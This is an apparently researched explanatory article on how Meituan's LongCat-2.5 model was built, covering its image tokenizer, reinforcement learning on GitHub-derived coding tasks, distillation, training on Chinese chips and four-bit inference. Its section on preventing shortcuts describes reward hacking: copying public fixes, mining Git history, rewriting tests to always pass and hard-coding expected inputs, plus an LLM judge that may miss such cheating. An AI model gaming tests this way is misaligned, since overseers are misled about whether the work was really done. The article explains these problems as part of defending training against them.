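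The tokenizer still reproduces small text poorly. The team had it encode and redraw 512-by-512-pixel images, then measured how much of the text a recognition program could read. With 64 codebooks, the program read 88% of the large text but only 12% of the small text. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the figures were 94% and 27%. At the lower resolution, the 64-codebook tokenizer averaged 52% across all text sizes, compared with 88% for the continuous image compressor from the image generator FLUX.1-dev.

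Reading text takes less information than redrawing it, because the language model has to distinguish an "e" from a "c" but doesn't need the exact color of every pixel along the edge. The version with 16 codebooks preserved only 3.5% of the small text at the lower resolution, yet an 8-billion-parameter language model using it scored 885 on OCRBench, close to the 896 that Zou and colleagues list for a Qwen3-VL model of the same size. The redrawing results are a reason to be careful with tiny print, but they don't measure how often the model will misread it.

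These results may not carry over directly to LongCat-2.5. According to *离散code能成为通用视觉表示吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, Meituan used "related methods" in LongCat-2.5, but descriptions from the model's launch match the older tokenizer. Zooming in on small code before giving the model a screenshot is the safest course, because larger letters spread over more tokens.

### The plot offered as evidence

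Meituan's technical blog on LongCat-2.5 gives a different kind of evidence that text and images work together. According to 智东西, the blog plots text and image embeddings from a smaller mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters. The text and image points are mixed together, and the team concluded that text and images had begun to merge into a shared space of meanings.

The LongCat-Next paper has the same kind of plot, made from 50,000 points. LongCat-Next's text and image dots are interwoven, Qwen3.5's partly overlap, and those of the older Qwen2.5-VL form mostly separate clusters. The team's idea is that words and pictures both describe the same world, so a model that understands both should represent them in similar ways.

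Such a plot is weak evidence. The team made it with t-SNE, which draws vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers as dots on a flat page. It is designed to keep close neighbors together, but it distorts larger distances, and the picture can change with the settings. Mixed dots also don't show that an image of a dog lies near the word "dog", which a shared space of meanings would require. LongCat-Next's image embeddings started as random numbers, and two sets of random vectors with the same spread would look mixed before the model had learned anything. A plot from before training would help rule this out.

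Separate clusters don't seem to do much harm, either. Zou and colleagues list the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL at 864 on OCRBench, one point below LongCat-Next. The plot also comes from a model with a sixteenth of LongCat-2.5's active parameters, so even if the team's conclusions are right for that model, they may not hold for LongCat-2.5. Training LongCat-2.5 both ways and comparing the results, as in the first table, would give much better evidence, but training a model of this size twice would be very expensive.

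### Why the tokens can be computed once

Because the encoder and codebooks are frozen, the same image always produces the same numbers. Meituan can therefore tokenize its training images once, in advance, and reuse the stored results. In a continuous model whose encoder keeps learning, an image's vectors change during training, so stored copies would go out of date.

Developers can also freeze a continuous encoder and store its output, but that takes far more space than storing codes. At eight two-byte codes per token, the 1,500-token screenshot takes 24 kilobytes. If each token were stored as a continuous vector of 6,144 two-byte numbers, the length used inside LongCat-Flash, the screenshot would take about 18 megabytes, or 768 times as much. An encoder with shorter vectors would need less space, but still more than the codes.

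The training system can also use stored tokens to determine each image's exact length before training starts. It can then pack images and text into sequences of equal length and divide the work more evenly between chips, which matters for training speed. 杨 reports that stored tokens also lower the cost of running the finished model. This should help most when an agent returns to an image it has already processed, because the tokenizer still has to process every new screenshot once.

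The drawback is that the tokenizer can't improve along with the language model. If it gives two different symbols the same codes, the language model can't learn to tell them apart. Meituan could switch to a better tokenizer, but it would have to convert all its training images again and retrain the language model to use the new codes.

### Video and image generation

Much less is public about video. The LongCat-Next team cut some videos into scenes, then combined key frames with text from the speech and the screen to make training documents that alternate between pictures and words. It also lists video among its mid-training data. But its table of vision results includes no video test, and 智东西's account of LongCat-2.5's tokenizer covers only images.

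If LongCat-2.5 treats a video as a series of separate images, length will be the main limit. At one frame per second and 1,500 tokens per frame, a million tokens would hold about 11 minutes of video. Halving each frame's width and height would extend that to about 44 minutes but make text in the video harder to read. These estimates are rough, and Meituan may handle video more efficiently.

LongCat-Next can also generate images. The language model runs once for each patch, and a small add-on network then predicts the patch's eight codes. A decoder with 400 million parameters turns the finished grid of codes into pixels, and another network sharpens the result, which would otherwise look too smooth. The model scored 84 on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right colors, numbers and positions. FLUX.1-dev, which only generates images, scored 66.

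The team also tested whether learning to generate images makes a model worse at understanding them. It trained one model on 50 billion tokens of each task and compared it with models trained on 100 billion tokens of a single task. After adjusting for the smaller amount of data per task, the combined model's error was 0.006 higher on understanding and 0.02 lower on generation. Learning to generate images therefore made understanding only slightly worse, at least in a small model.

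Nothing published about LongCat-2.5 indicates that it can generate images. TechNode described the September preview as adding image understanding, and the launch reports explain how the model takes in images but don't mention a decoder for producing them. For the web pages and 3D scenes in Meituan's demonstrations, the model wrote code that a browser then rendered.

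## How was it trained to carry out long coding tasks?

After pretraining, a model can continue a half-written program but has had little practice at completing a whole task. Meituan used two methods to train LongCat-2.5 to do this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. In a coding task, each complete attempt, called a rollout, can include hundreds of rounds of reading files, changing code and running commands.

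Franzen lists a score of 64.6 for LongCat-2.5 on DeepSWE, a test of repairing software, up from 9.7 for LongCat-2.0. Between the two versions, Meituan changed the long-text training, the tasks, the reinforcement learning and the final merging of expert models. 杨 reports that the improvement came from the whole chain of training steps rather than any single adjustment. That may be true, but the launch coverage mentions no ablations, in which Meituan would have retrained the model without one of the steps. Without ablations, nobody outside the company can tell how much each step contributed.

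### From a GitHub fix to a training task

Meituan takes its coding tasks from public GitHub projects and its internal work, according to 智东西, which gives the fullest account of the process. On GitHub, users describe a problem in an "issue", and a developer proposes a change to the code in a "pull request". A pull request that resolves an issue is useful for training because it pairs a problem description with a working solution.

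Meituan's system selects suitable pull requests and automatically builds an environment for each one. Suppose a user reports that a date library rejects 29 February 2024, and a developer corrects its leap-year rule in a pull request. The environment would contain a copy of the project from before the correction, the other software it needs, and a terminal for running commands. The model gets a description of the problem but not the developer's solution.

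The system also generates tests, which are short programs that check what the code does. A fail-to-pass test must fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. In this example, it could check whether the library can read 29 February 2024. A pass-to-pass test must pass on both versions, and could check a date such as 3 March 2024. This prevents a model from fixing leap days in a way that breaks ordinary dates.

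Running both kinds of test on both versions of the code shows whether the task is valid. If the leap-day test passes on the old code, it doesn't detect the bug. If it fails on the corrected code, the test or the environment is faulty, because the developer's solution is known to work.

The model might then search the project for the leap-year rule, change a line, run the library's tests, read an error message and try again. When the model stops, the system runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests on the resulting code. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

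### Learning from a group of attempts

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because the task may have been easy. A common solution is to have the model attempt the same task several times and compare each reward with the group's average. The difference is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and G is the number of attempts. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The two successful attempts each have an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and the six failures each have 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training then makes the tokens the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and those it wrote in the failed attempts less likely. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would change these advantages to about +1.73 and −0.58.

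If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. The group then produces no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the weights, and the model learns nothing from it, however much computation it took. 智东西 reports that Meituan's system filters out such groups for this reason. This suggests that LongCat-2.5 learns by comparing attempts within a group, as did Meituan's first reasoning model, described in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025).

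Hard tasks produce many useless groups, in which every attempt fails. If the model solves a task half the time, 99% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures. If it solves the task only 5% of the time, about 34% will (1 − 0.95⁸). Getting 100 useful groups would take about 101 groups of the first task and 297 of the second. Meituan's system therefore starts more attempts than it needs and adjusts the surplus according to how often the model passes.

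The basic method also assigns credit crudely, giving every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the model spends an hour on a wrong idea before finding the right one, the tokens from that hour get the same positive advantage as the rest. Over many groups, useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures, but long attempts make it harder to tell which steps mattered.

### Faulty tests and failed runs

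All of this depends on accurate tests. A test can reject a correct solution (a false negative). For the date library, a test might require exact wording in an error message that the issue never mentioned. A test can also accept a bad solution (a false positive). If the only leap-day test uses 2024, the model could pass by adding an exception for that year.

False negatives can teach the model to avoid correct work. If three of eight attempts are correct but an overly strict test rejects two of them, the average reward is 0.125. The accepted attempt has an advantage of +0.875, while the two rejected ones have −0.125, the same as the five wrong attempts. With a repaired test, all three correct attempts would have an advantage of +0.625.

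Meituan kept revising its tests during training. The team analyzed false negatives and false positives, then corrected the fail-to-pass tests and added new ones to cover more of each task description. For the date library, this could mean no longer requiring exact wording and adding tests for 2028, which is a leap year, and 1900, which was not. The 1900 test would catch the common mistake of treating every year divisible by four as a leap year.

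The team also used the model's latest attempts and pass rates to relabel and filter tasks. A pass rate alone isn't enough to identify a faulty task, because eight failures could mean that the task is too hard or that no correct solution can pass its tests. A person or another model has to look at the attempts to find out which.

The problems from GitHub are ones that human developers have solved, which aren't necessarily the ones agents find hard. To keep adding data on the model's weak points, Meituan also turned failed runs by real agents into training tasks that can be reproduced and checked, IT之家 reports.

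An agent might change a shop's checkout page correctly but fail to update the program that sends receipts. To turn this failure into a task, the team would have to restore the files to their state before the agent started, give the model the same instruction, and test both the page and the receipts. If the agent had used an outside website, the team would also have to include a copy of it in the environment, since the live site could change between attempts.

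These tasks are harder to verify than those from GitHub because a failed run doesn't come with a working solution. A person or a stronger model could write one, or the team could wait for one of LongCat-2.5's own attempts that seemed to succeed and use that. The launch reports don't say which method Meituan used. They also don't say whether the failed runs came from Meituan's own staff and products or from outside API customers.

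### Pausing slow attempts

One attempt at a long task might finish in ten minutes, while another compiles a large program 20 times and takes five hours. The simplest training systems are synchronous, meaning they wait for every attempt in a batch to finish before updating the model, so one slow attempt can leave most of the chips idle. The LongCat team's earlier *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) lists this variation in length among the main difficulties of training agents. That model's training system could run 32,000 environments at once.

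LongCat-2.5's training uses partial rollouts to reduce the time spent waiting for slow attempts to finish. For a batch of 1,000 attempts, the system might start 1,280. Once 1,000 have finished, it pauses the other 280, updates the model and resumes those attempts. They keep their existing text and command results, but the updated model writes the rest.

Throwing away the 280 unfinished attempts instead would waste the work already done and remove mostly the longest attempts, the ones most needed to train a model for long tasks.

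A drawback of pausing is that several versions of the model may have written parts of the same attempt. Meituan's earlier system, DORA, kept each attempt consistent with a single version and was up to three times as fast as synchronous training, according to BestHub's *How LongCat-Flash-Thinking Sets New SOTA in Open‑Source AI Inference*, a repost of an article by Meituan's technical team. Meituan probably gave up this consistency for LongCat-2.5 because older versions would have to stay loaded until their slowest attempts finished, which takes a lot of memory with 1.6 trillion parameters.

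### Correcting for stale data

An attempt that an older version of the model began is partly stale. The basic update rule is correct only for text that the current model wrote, since it works by making the model's own good choices more likely. To correct for the difference, training systems usually compute a probability ratio for each token:

ratio = P_new(token | earlier text) / P_old(token | earlier text)

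P_old is the token's probability under the model version that wrote it, and P_new is its probability under the version now in training. If P_old is 20% and P_new is 30%, the ratio P_new/P_old is 1.5, so the system multiplies the token's advantage by 1.5.

A few tokens with very large ratios can dominate an update and make training unstable. The usual remedy is clipping, which limits the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, multiplies the advantage by both the clipped and the unclipped ratio, then trains on the smaller result. The table shows the effect on a token that the old model gave a probability of 20%, using the advantages from the group with two passes in eight.

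| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Product without clipping | Product with clipping | Effect of training on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | +0.75 | 1.125 | **0.90** | None |
| 30% | 1.5 | −0.25 | **−0.375** | −0.30 | Lowers its probability |
| 10% | 0.5 | +0.75 | **0.375** | 0.60 | Raises its probability |
| 10% | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | **−0.20** | None |

The smaller result is in bold. In the first row, the token comes from a successful attempt and has already become much more likely. The clipped product stays at 0.90 even if the token's probability rises further, so training no longer pushes that probability up. In the second row, the token comes from a failed attempt and has become more likely, but training can still lower its probability.

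According to 智东西, Meituan's version clips the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. This also limits the ratio, which equals e raised to that difference. For example, a limit of ±0.2 would keep the ratio between about 0.82 and 1.22. Meituan may not use PPO's rule of taking the smaller result. Another common method keeps every token in the update and only limits its ratio.

Meituan's system also adjusts each token's influence according to the accumulated difference between versions of the model. Small differences add up over a long attempt. If the new model were 1.01 times as likely as the old one to produce each of 1,000 tokens, no single token would look unusual, but the new model would be about 21,000 times as likely to write the whole passage. It's unclear from 智东西's summary whether Meituan adds up the differences along the attempt or across successive versions of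 the model. Either way, the aim is to keep text written by older versions from pushing the update in the wrong direction.

Clipping the ratio makes training more stable, but the clipped ratio no longer corrects for the full difference. Most asynchronous systems emphasize speed, and their effects on stability and final performance are largely unstudied, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from July 2026. The launch reports don't compare LongCat-2.5 trained with and without partial rollouts, so they don't show whether saving time this way reduced accuracy.

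The ratio can also differ from 1 when the weights are identical, because training systems often use one program to generate attempts and another to update the model, and the two may round numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can change which expert the router picks, and so noticeably change the token's probability. IT之家 reports that Meituan made the numbers in generation and training consistent, which should reduce this error.

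### Preventing shortcuts

A model trained to pass tests may learn ways to pass them without doing the task, which is called reward gaming or reward hacking. Tasks from GitHub are especially open to this because their solutions are public, and a model with internet access could copy the change from the original pull request. Meituan's environments therefore have no network connection.

The answer may also be inside the environment. Git, the version-control program that GitHub projects use, stores a project's earlier versions and sometimes later ones. If the team had copied the date library with its full history, the model could have found the developer's correction with one command. File caches may also hold a compiled or downloaded copy of the corrected library. Meituan erases both the Git history and the caches.

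These measures can't remove what the model learned in pretraining. If the corrected date library was in its training data, the model might reproduce the solution from memory. Tasks from Meituan's internal work should be less affected, since their code is less likely to be public.

A model can also game the tests while editing only the files it is supposed to change. It could rewrite a test so that it always passes, or write code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer. Meituan uses another language model to judge the whole attempt, including the steps that led to the final code. In the leap-year example, the judge could detect that the model had added an exception for 2024 and left the general rule unchanged.

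The judge can make mistakes too. If it misses a kind of cheating, training will reward that cheating, and the model may learn to do it in ways the judge doesn't recognize. If it mistakes an unusual solution for cheating, training will discourage good work. Outsiders would need to know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake to weigh these risks, and the launch coverage doesn't include that.

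Meituan also penalizes the model for repeating its thinking or its tool calls. A stuck agent may run the same failing test ten times without changing anything, or keep restating its plan, which wastes time and fills the context window. But repetition is sometimes useful, such as rerunning a test that fails only occasionally, so too strong a penalty could make the model less careful.

The team handled excessive thinking differently, by redistributing the reward among the successful attempts when the model thought for too long or the length of its thinking grew too quickly during training. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, and one of them used four times as much thinking as the other. The system could give the shorter one a reward of 1.2 and the longer one 0.8. The group's average would still be 0.25, so the successful attempts would have advantages of +0.95 and +0.55, and the failures would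 remain at −0.25.

With these illustrative numbers, a long success gets a much higher reward than a failure, but a lower one than a short success. Changing only the rewards for successes avoids a problem with a simple length penalty, which would also apply to failed attempts and could teach the model to give up early on hard tasks.

### Training in several harnesses

A model that programs well can still do badly in an unfamiliar harness. One harness may offer a tool that replaces a given piece of text, another may expect a complete list of changes, and a third may offer only a terminal. A model that has practiced with only the first may keep calling a tool that the others don't have.

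*KAT Coder V2.5 Dev*, the model card for a competing coding model, describes this problem. It attributes some differences in test scores to a mismatch between the tools that the models preferred and those that the test harness allowed, rather than to a lack of ability. The task would still have failed for a user with that harness.

Meituan first trained LongCat-2.5 on supervised examples, a stage called a "cold start", which covered only a few tasks and harnesses. It then used a mixture of tasks and harnesses for reinforcement learning. According to 智东西, the mixed training helped the model adapt to similar tasks and to different harnesses. This is plausible, because a behavior that works in only one harness earns less reward when the harness keeps changing. Comparing the model with a version trained in one harness, using a harness new to both, would be a good test.

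Meituan had a practical reason to want this flexibility, since customers were already using the model's predecessor in several outside harnesses. In June, 杨 reported that a preview of LongCat-2.0 ranked first in monthly use with Hermes, second with Claude Code and third with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Meituan's update notes for the September preview of LongCat-2.5, reproduced in IT之家's *美团上线LongCat-2.5-Preview模型* (2026), also list Hermes and Kilo Code among the outside harnesses that work well with the model.

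Real tools also fail in ways that tidy training environments don't reproduce. Meituan Technology Team's *How LongCat‑Flash‑Thinking‑2601 Achieves Real‑World Generalization for Agents* describes how Meituan systematically added noise, meaning deliberate imperfections, to the training environments for an earlier agent model. The launch reports for LongCat-2.5 don't mention this method, though the failed runs from real agents may serve some of the same purpose.

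### Merging the expert models

Meituan wanted LongCat-2.5 to do more than repair software, so it trained separate groups of expert models for agent work, reasoning and interaction. These experts are complete models, unlike the small sub-networks inside a mixture-of-experts layer. The agent experts handle tasks with many steps, the reasoning experts solve problems in a single answer, and the interaction experts focus on following detailed instructions and on user experience. The groups' training also covered defenses against unsafe requests.

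According to BestHub, Meituan trained LongCat-Flash-Thinking separately on science and mathematics, coding, and agent tasks because training in all these areas at once can be unstable. It then fused the results into one model. For LongCat-2.0 and LongCat-2.5, Meituan merged the expert models by on-policy distillation, in which a "student" model learns from several "teachers".

杨 writes in the June article that a gating network chooses the most suitable group of experts whenever LongCat-2.0 answers a request. This is hard to reconcile with distillation, which puts the expert teachers' abilities into one student so that the teachers aren't needed afterward. 杨 may have confused the expert models with the sub-networks that the gating network chooses between.

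In on-policy distillation, the student learns from text it writes itself. At each token, the teacher computes its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to them. An agent expert teaches the student on agent tasks, a reasoning expert on reasoning tasks, and so on. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that a teacher has written, so it gets little practice at recovering from mistakes the teacher wouldn't make.

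The system measures the gap between student and teacher with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. One common form is:

D(student ‖ teacher) = Σ P_student(v) × ln [P_student(v) / P_teacher(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Take a vocabulary of three words, "calendar", "year" and "month". If the student gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the divergence is:

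0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.405

Training would make the student less likely to write "calendar" and more likely to write "year". Swapping the student and teacher in the formula would give about 0.373. It would also change what the student learns, because the form above strongly penalizes the student for choosing words that the teacher rates as very unlikely, while the swapped form penalizes it for giving too little probability to words that the teacher rates as likely. 智东西 reports that Meituan uses the KL divergence over the full vocabulary but doesn't give the order.

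A method that needs less computation uses only the word the student wrote. In the example, this would give 1.10 for "calendar", −0.85 for "year" and 0 for "month". These values average 0.405 over many tries, but any single one is a poor estimate. Using the full vocabulary gives the exact figure every time. It also provides much more feedback than reinforcement learning, where an attempt of 100,000 tokens may receive only one reward, at the end.

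### Prefix cuts and tree attention

On-policy distillation is difficult for long tasks. Having the student write every attempt from the beginning is slow, and an early mistake could lead it into situations the teacher has rarely encountered, where the teacher's feedback may be poor. Meituan therefore starts the student partway through attempts the teacher has written.

The system cuts each of the teacher's replies at fixed intervals. The text before a cut is called a prefix, and the student continues from there for a limited length. If a reply had 4,000 tokens and the interval were 1,000, the student could start at the beginning and after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, writing up to 1,000 tokens each time. Its text would stay close to the teacher's. But the student gets less practice at recovering from its own early mistakes, which was a main reason for letting it write the text.

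The prefixes overlap almost completely, and processing each one separately would repeat most of the computation. So Meituan sends prefixes from the same attempt to the same inference engine, the program that runs the model. The engine processes the shared text once and keeps the intermediate results in memory for all the continuations.

Tree attention makes a similar saving when the system updates the student. It arranges the teacher's attempt as the trunk of a tree and the student's continuations as branches. A token on a branch can draw only on earlier tokens in that branch and on the trunk up to the point where the branch begins, so the student's probabilities are the same as if the system had processed each continuation separately.

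Suppose the 4,000-token reply came after 100,000 tokens of earlier work. The four sequences, each with its own continuation, would have 101,000, 102,000, 103,000 and 104,000 tokens, for a total of 410,000. A tree includes the 103,000 tokens before the last cut only once, plus 4,000 for the branches, so it has 107,000 tokens, about a quarter as many. The system can then compute the update for all four continuations in one pass. The tree saves more tokens when the shared history is longer, so it helps most with the long agent tasks that Meituan most wanted the student to learn.

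## How was it trained and run on Chinese chips?

Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.5 entirely on Chinese chips. 秦 reported the claim on launch day, and the company also makes it on its blog, according to Techkoll's *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska chip* (2026), a short Swedish article written by AI with a human reviewer. The launch coverage doesn't give the maker or number of the training chips.

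### Evidence pointing to Huawei

More is known about LongCat-2.0. Meituan wrote in June that it had pretrained that model on "over 50K AI ASICs". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, here the arithmetic of neural networks. Nugraha's *LongCat 2.0: inside Meituan's 1.6T open-weight model* (2026), a review on a software company's website, compares the news coverage with Meituan's English launch post, which refers only to "alternative hardware platforms" and doesn't name a chipmaker or use the word "Chinese".

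The best clue that Meituan used Huawei chips comes from a post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Shen noticed that Meituan had credited the Huawei Collective Communication Library (HCCL) with making training more stable. Huawei's chips use this library to exchange data, as Nvidia's chips use NCCL. Meituan would have had little reason to use HCCL on another company's chips.

The chips' memory size is also consistent with Huawei. Meituan wrote that its chips had significantly less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. A setup guide for another Chinese model, vLLM's *Kimi K2.5*, lists a Huawei server with 16 processors of 64 gigabytes each. Other chips also have less than 80 gigabytes, so this is weaker evidence than HCCL. Some commentators name a specific Huawei AI chip, the Ascend 910C. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a browser company's summary of Meituan's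 account, notes that this is an inference Meituan hasn't confirmed.

Caixin reported that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX all announced that their hardware supported LongCat-2.0. This means their chips can run the finished model, but it doesn't show that Meituan trained it on them. The one public link between LongCat-2.5 and Huawei is a Techkoll report, relayed from another technology site, that a sample installation of the model runs on 194 Ascend chips. That doesn't show that Meituan trained the model on Ascend chips either.

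Huawei probably supplied the chips for LongCat-2.0 and is a reasonable guess for LongCat-2.5. Meituan may not have used the same 50,000-chip cluster for both models. LongCat-2.5 could have needed far fewer chips if its training started from LongCat-2.0's weights. The published weights don't record which chips were used to train them.

### US export controls

The chips' maker matters because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Standard lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies trying to depend less on American chips for training. In September 2025, Meituan was still quoting speeds on Nvidia chips, saying that LongCat-Flash could write 100 tokens per second on H800s, according to China Economic Review's *Meituan enters open-source AI race*.

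Running a model on Chinese chips is easier than training one on them. A few hundred chips can answer a user's request, and if they fail, another group can take over. Pretraining keeps thousands of chips working on the same set of weights for weeks, and one faulty chip can stop or spoil the others' work. LongCat-2.0 used Chinese chips for both pretraining and running the finished model, while Shen reports that DeepSeek's V4-pro, a model of similar size released in April, used them only for running it.

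The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* says LongCat-2.0 is apparently China's first competitive trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware. If so, export controls haven't stopped Chinese companies from training very large models, though they may have made it slower or more expensive. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) attributes the result to software that gets high performance out of less advanced chips. Meituan has described much of that software.

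### Fitting the model into memory

Each chip used for LongCat-2.5 has less than 80 gigabytes of memory, according to 智东西. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights alone take up 3.2 terabytes, so holding them in memory would take more than 40 of these chips.

Training needs several more numbers for each parameter. In a typical setup, the system stores a two-byte gradient, a more precise four-byte copy of the weight, and at least four bytes for the optimizer, which calculates how much to change each weight. With the weight itself, that makes at least 12 bytes per parameter, or 19.2 terabytes in total, enough to fill 240 chips before the model processes any text.

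Long texts also take up memory. LongCat-Flash uses vectors of 6,144 numbers, so storing one vector for each of a million tokens takes about 12 gigabytes. Training has to keep results from every layer until it has computed the gradients. Storing one vector per token for each of LongCat-Flash's 28 layers would take about 344 gigabytes, and LongCat-2.5 is larger.

Meituan's training system divides the work in three ways at once.

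| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) | A slice of the parameters | Parameters needed for the next layer |
| Expert parallelism | A few experts from each layer | Token vectors going to and from the experts |
| Context parallelism | One stretch of a long text | Information about tokens in the other stretches |

In FSDP, each chip permanently stores only its own slice of a layer's parameters. Just before the layer runs, the chips send one another their slices, and afterwards each chip deletes the ones it received. The chips therefore have to send the parameters again every time the layer runs.

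Experts are too large to pass around like this for every layer, so expert parallelism leaves them in place and moves the tokens. If a layer had 512 experts, as in LongCat-Flash, and the system spread them over 256 chips, each chip would hold two. A token assigned to eight experts might have to go to eight chips.

Context parallelism splits the text across chips. With a million tokens and 256 chips, each chip would handle about 3,900 tokens, and its share of the 344 gigabytes would be 1.3 gigabytes. But a token near the end of a program may depend on a definition near the beginning, which is on another chip, so before each attention layer the chips share the compressed records that attention uses to look up earlier tokens.

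### Keeping traffic inside a superpod

All three methods save memory but add traffic between chips, so they work well only over a fast network. A superpod is a large group of machines joined by such a network. The superpods used for LongCat-2.0 had up to 48 machines each, with slower links between superpods.

Meituan matched the size of the groups to the superpod for LongCat-2.5. 智东西 reports that Meituan split the parameters and the experts each across exactly as many chips as one superpod contains, and split each text across at most that many. This keeps the three kinds of traffic in the table on the fast internal network as far as possible.

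At LongCat-Flash's 1,152 bytes per token in each attention layer, the records for a million tokens take up about 1.15 gigabytes per layer. A 200-gigabit-per-second network card, the speed Tabbit lists for LongCat-2.0's serving system, would take 46 milliseconds to deliver one layer's records to a chip, or 2.6 seconds for 56 attention layers. The chip may have to wait for much of that time. According to Tabbit, superpods raised LongCat-2.0's pretraining throughput by about 30%, though Tabbit could not recheck this figure against Meituan's original post.

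Even a superpod can run short of memory. In a hypothetical superpod with 256 chips, each chip would hold 12.5 gigabytes of weights, 12.5 of gradients, and 50 of precise copies and optimizer data. This total of 75 gigabytes would leave almost no room for the text.

Meituan keeps the weights that the chips need in every layer within one superpod but splits the last part again, spreading the precise copies and optimizer data across several. With four superpods, the 50 gigabytes per chip would fall to 12.5, and the total to 37.5. The slower links between superpods matter less here because the optimizer runs only once per update, after the model has processed the whole batch.

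LongCat-2.5's system also splits its N-gram tables, its ordinary token table and the final layer that scores possible next tokens across chips. LongCat-2.0's N-gram tables have 135 billion parameters, or 270 gigabytes at two bytes each, so no single chip could hold them. The image encoder needs no memory during this stage because Meituan computes the image tokens in advance.

### Copying busy experts

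Spreading experts across chips can also leave some chips idle. The router may send far more tokens to one expert than to the others, for instance when a batch is mostly Python code. The chip with that expert then takes longer, and the rest have to wait for it before starting the next layer.

Suppose four chips each hold one expert and receive 2,200, 600, 600 and 600 tokens. The average is 1,000, but the layer can't finish until the first chip has processed all 2,200. If the system copies the busy expert to the second chip and moves 800 tokens there, the loads become 1,400, 1,400, 600 and 600, and the layer finishes in 64% of the original time.

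Based on LongCat-Flash's published sizes, one expert has about 38 million parameters, or 76 megabytes. Copying it to another chip takes as much traffic as sending the vectors of about 6,000 tokens, and the system must later combine the gradients from both copies. In the four-chip example, that might not be worthwhile to save 800 tokens' worth of waiting, but it probably would be in a batch with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

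LongCat-2.5's system, which builds on a method called MoonEP, therefore copies experts only when the imbalance passes a set threshold. The router's own balancing, described earlier for LongCat-Flash, works on the average over many batches, so copying handles the individual batches that are still uneven.

### An 86% gain over what?

With these changes, each chip processed 86% more data in the same time, so a job that had taken 100 hours would take about 54 on the same number of chips.

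Meituan measured this gain on supervised fine-tuning with long sequences. Pretraining uses mostly shorter texts, which need less memory, so the gain there could well be smaller. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts and waiting for tools, and a faster update step doesn't shorten that time.

The baseline is also hard to interpret. 秦 and 智东西 both say it was distributed data parallelism (DDP). In plain DDP, every chip keeps a complete copy of the model, processes different data and averages its gradients with the others. A chip with 80 gigabytes can't hold all of LongCat-2.5, so Meituan must already have split the model in some other way for the baseline, perhaps with the methods it had used for LongCat-2.0, and used DDP only between groups of chips.

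The 86% gain would be impressive if the baseline was a carefully tuned system, but fairly ordinary if it was a first attempt. For LongCat-2.0, Meituan reported an improvement of over 35% and described the baseline more plainly, as a "naive implementation". The two percentages have different baselines, so multiplying them would not give the total progress.

### Keeping thousands of chips in step

A large training run also has to survive chip failures. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would average more than one failure an hour. LongCat-2.0's software had to detect such failures, continue with fewer chips and bring repaired ones back. 杨 reported in June that these measures, together with better handling of HCCL errors, had cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%. Meituan didn't give the rate itself.

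Some faults make a chip return a wrong number instead of stopping it. These are harder to catch, partly because working chips can also give different results. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 100, since each 0.4 would be rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first would give 100.8, which rounds to 101.

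Meituan wrote operations that always add numbers in the same order. Two runs with the same input should then match bit for bit, so any difference points to a fault. Meituan says it never went back to an earlier saved version during LongCat-2.0's pretraining, and that the model recovered from any jump in error. If accurate, this is better evidence for the chips than the throughput percentages are. It covers a complete run on a very large cluster and doesn't depend on a baseline, though that run trained the older model rather than LongCat-2.5.

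### Running the model with four-bit numbers

Meituan also runs LongCat-2.5 for its users on Chinese chips, and memory is again the main constraint. It stores each of the experts' weights in four bits and rounds the activations, the numbers passing through the experts, to four bits too. This form of quantization, or storing numbers in fewer bits, is called W4A4.

Four bits can represent only 16 levels, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The system divides each number by a chosen step size and rounds the result to the nearest level. In this example, the step is 0.1 for the weights and 0.3 for the activations.

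| Weight | Level | Value after rounding | Activation | Level | Value after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 7 | 2.1 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 | −1.4 | −5 | −1.5 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 |

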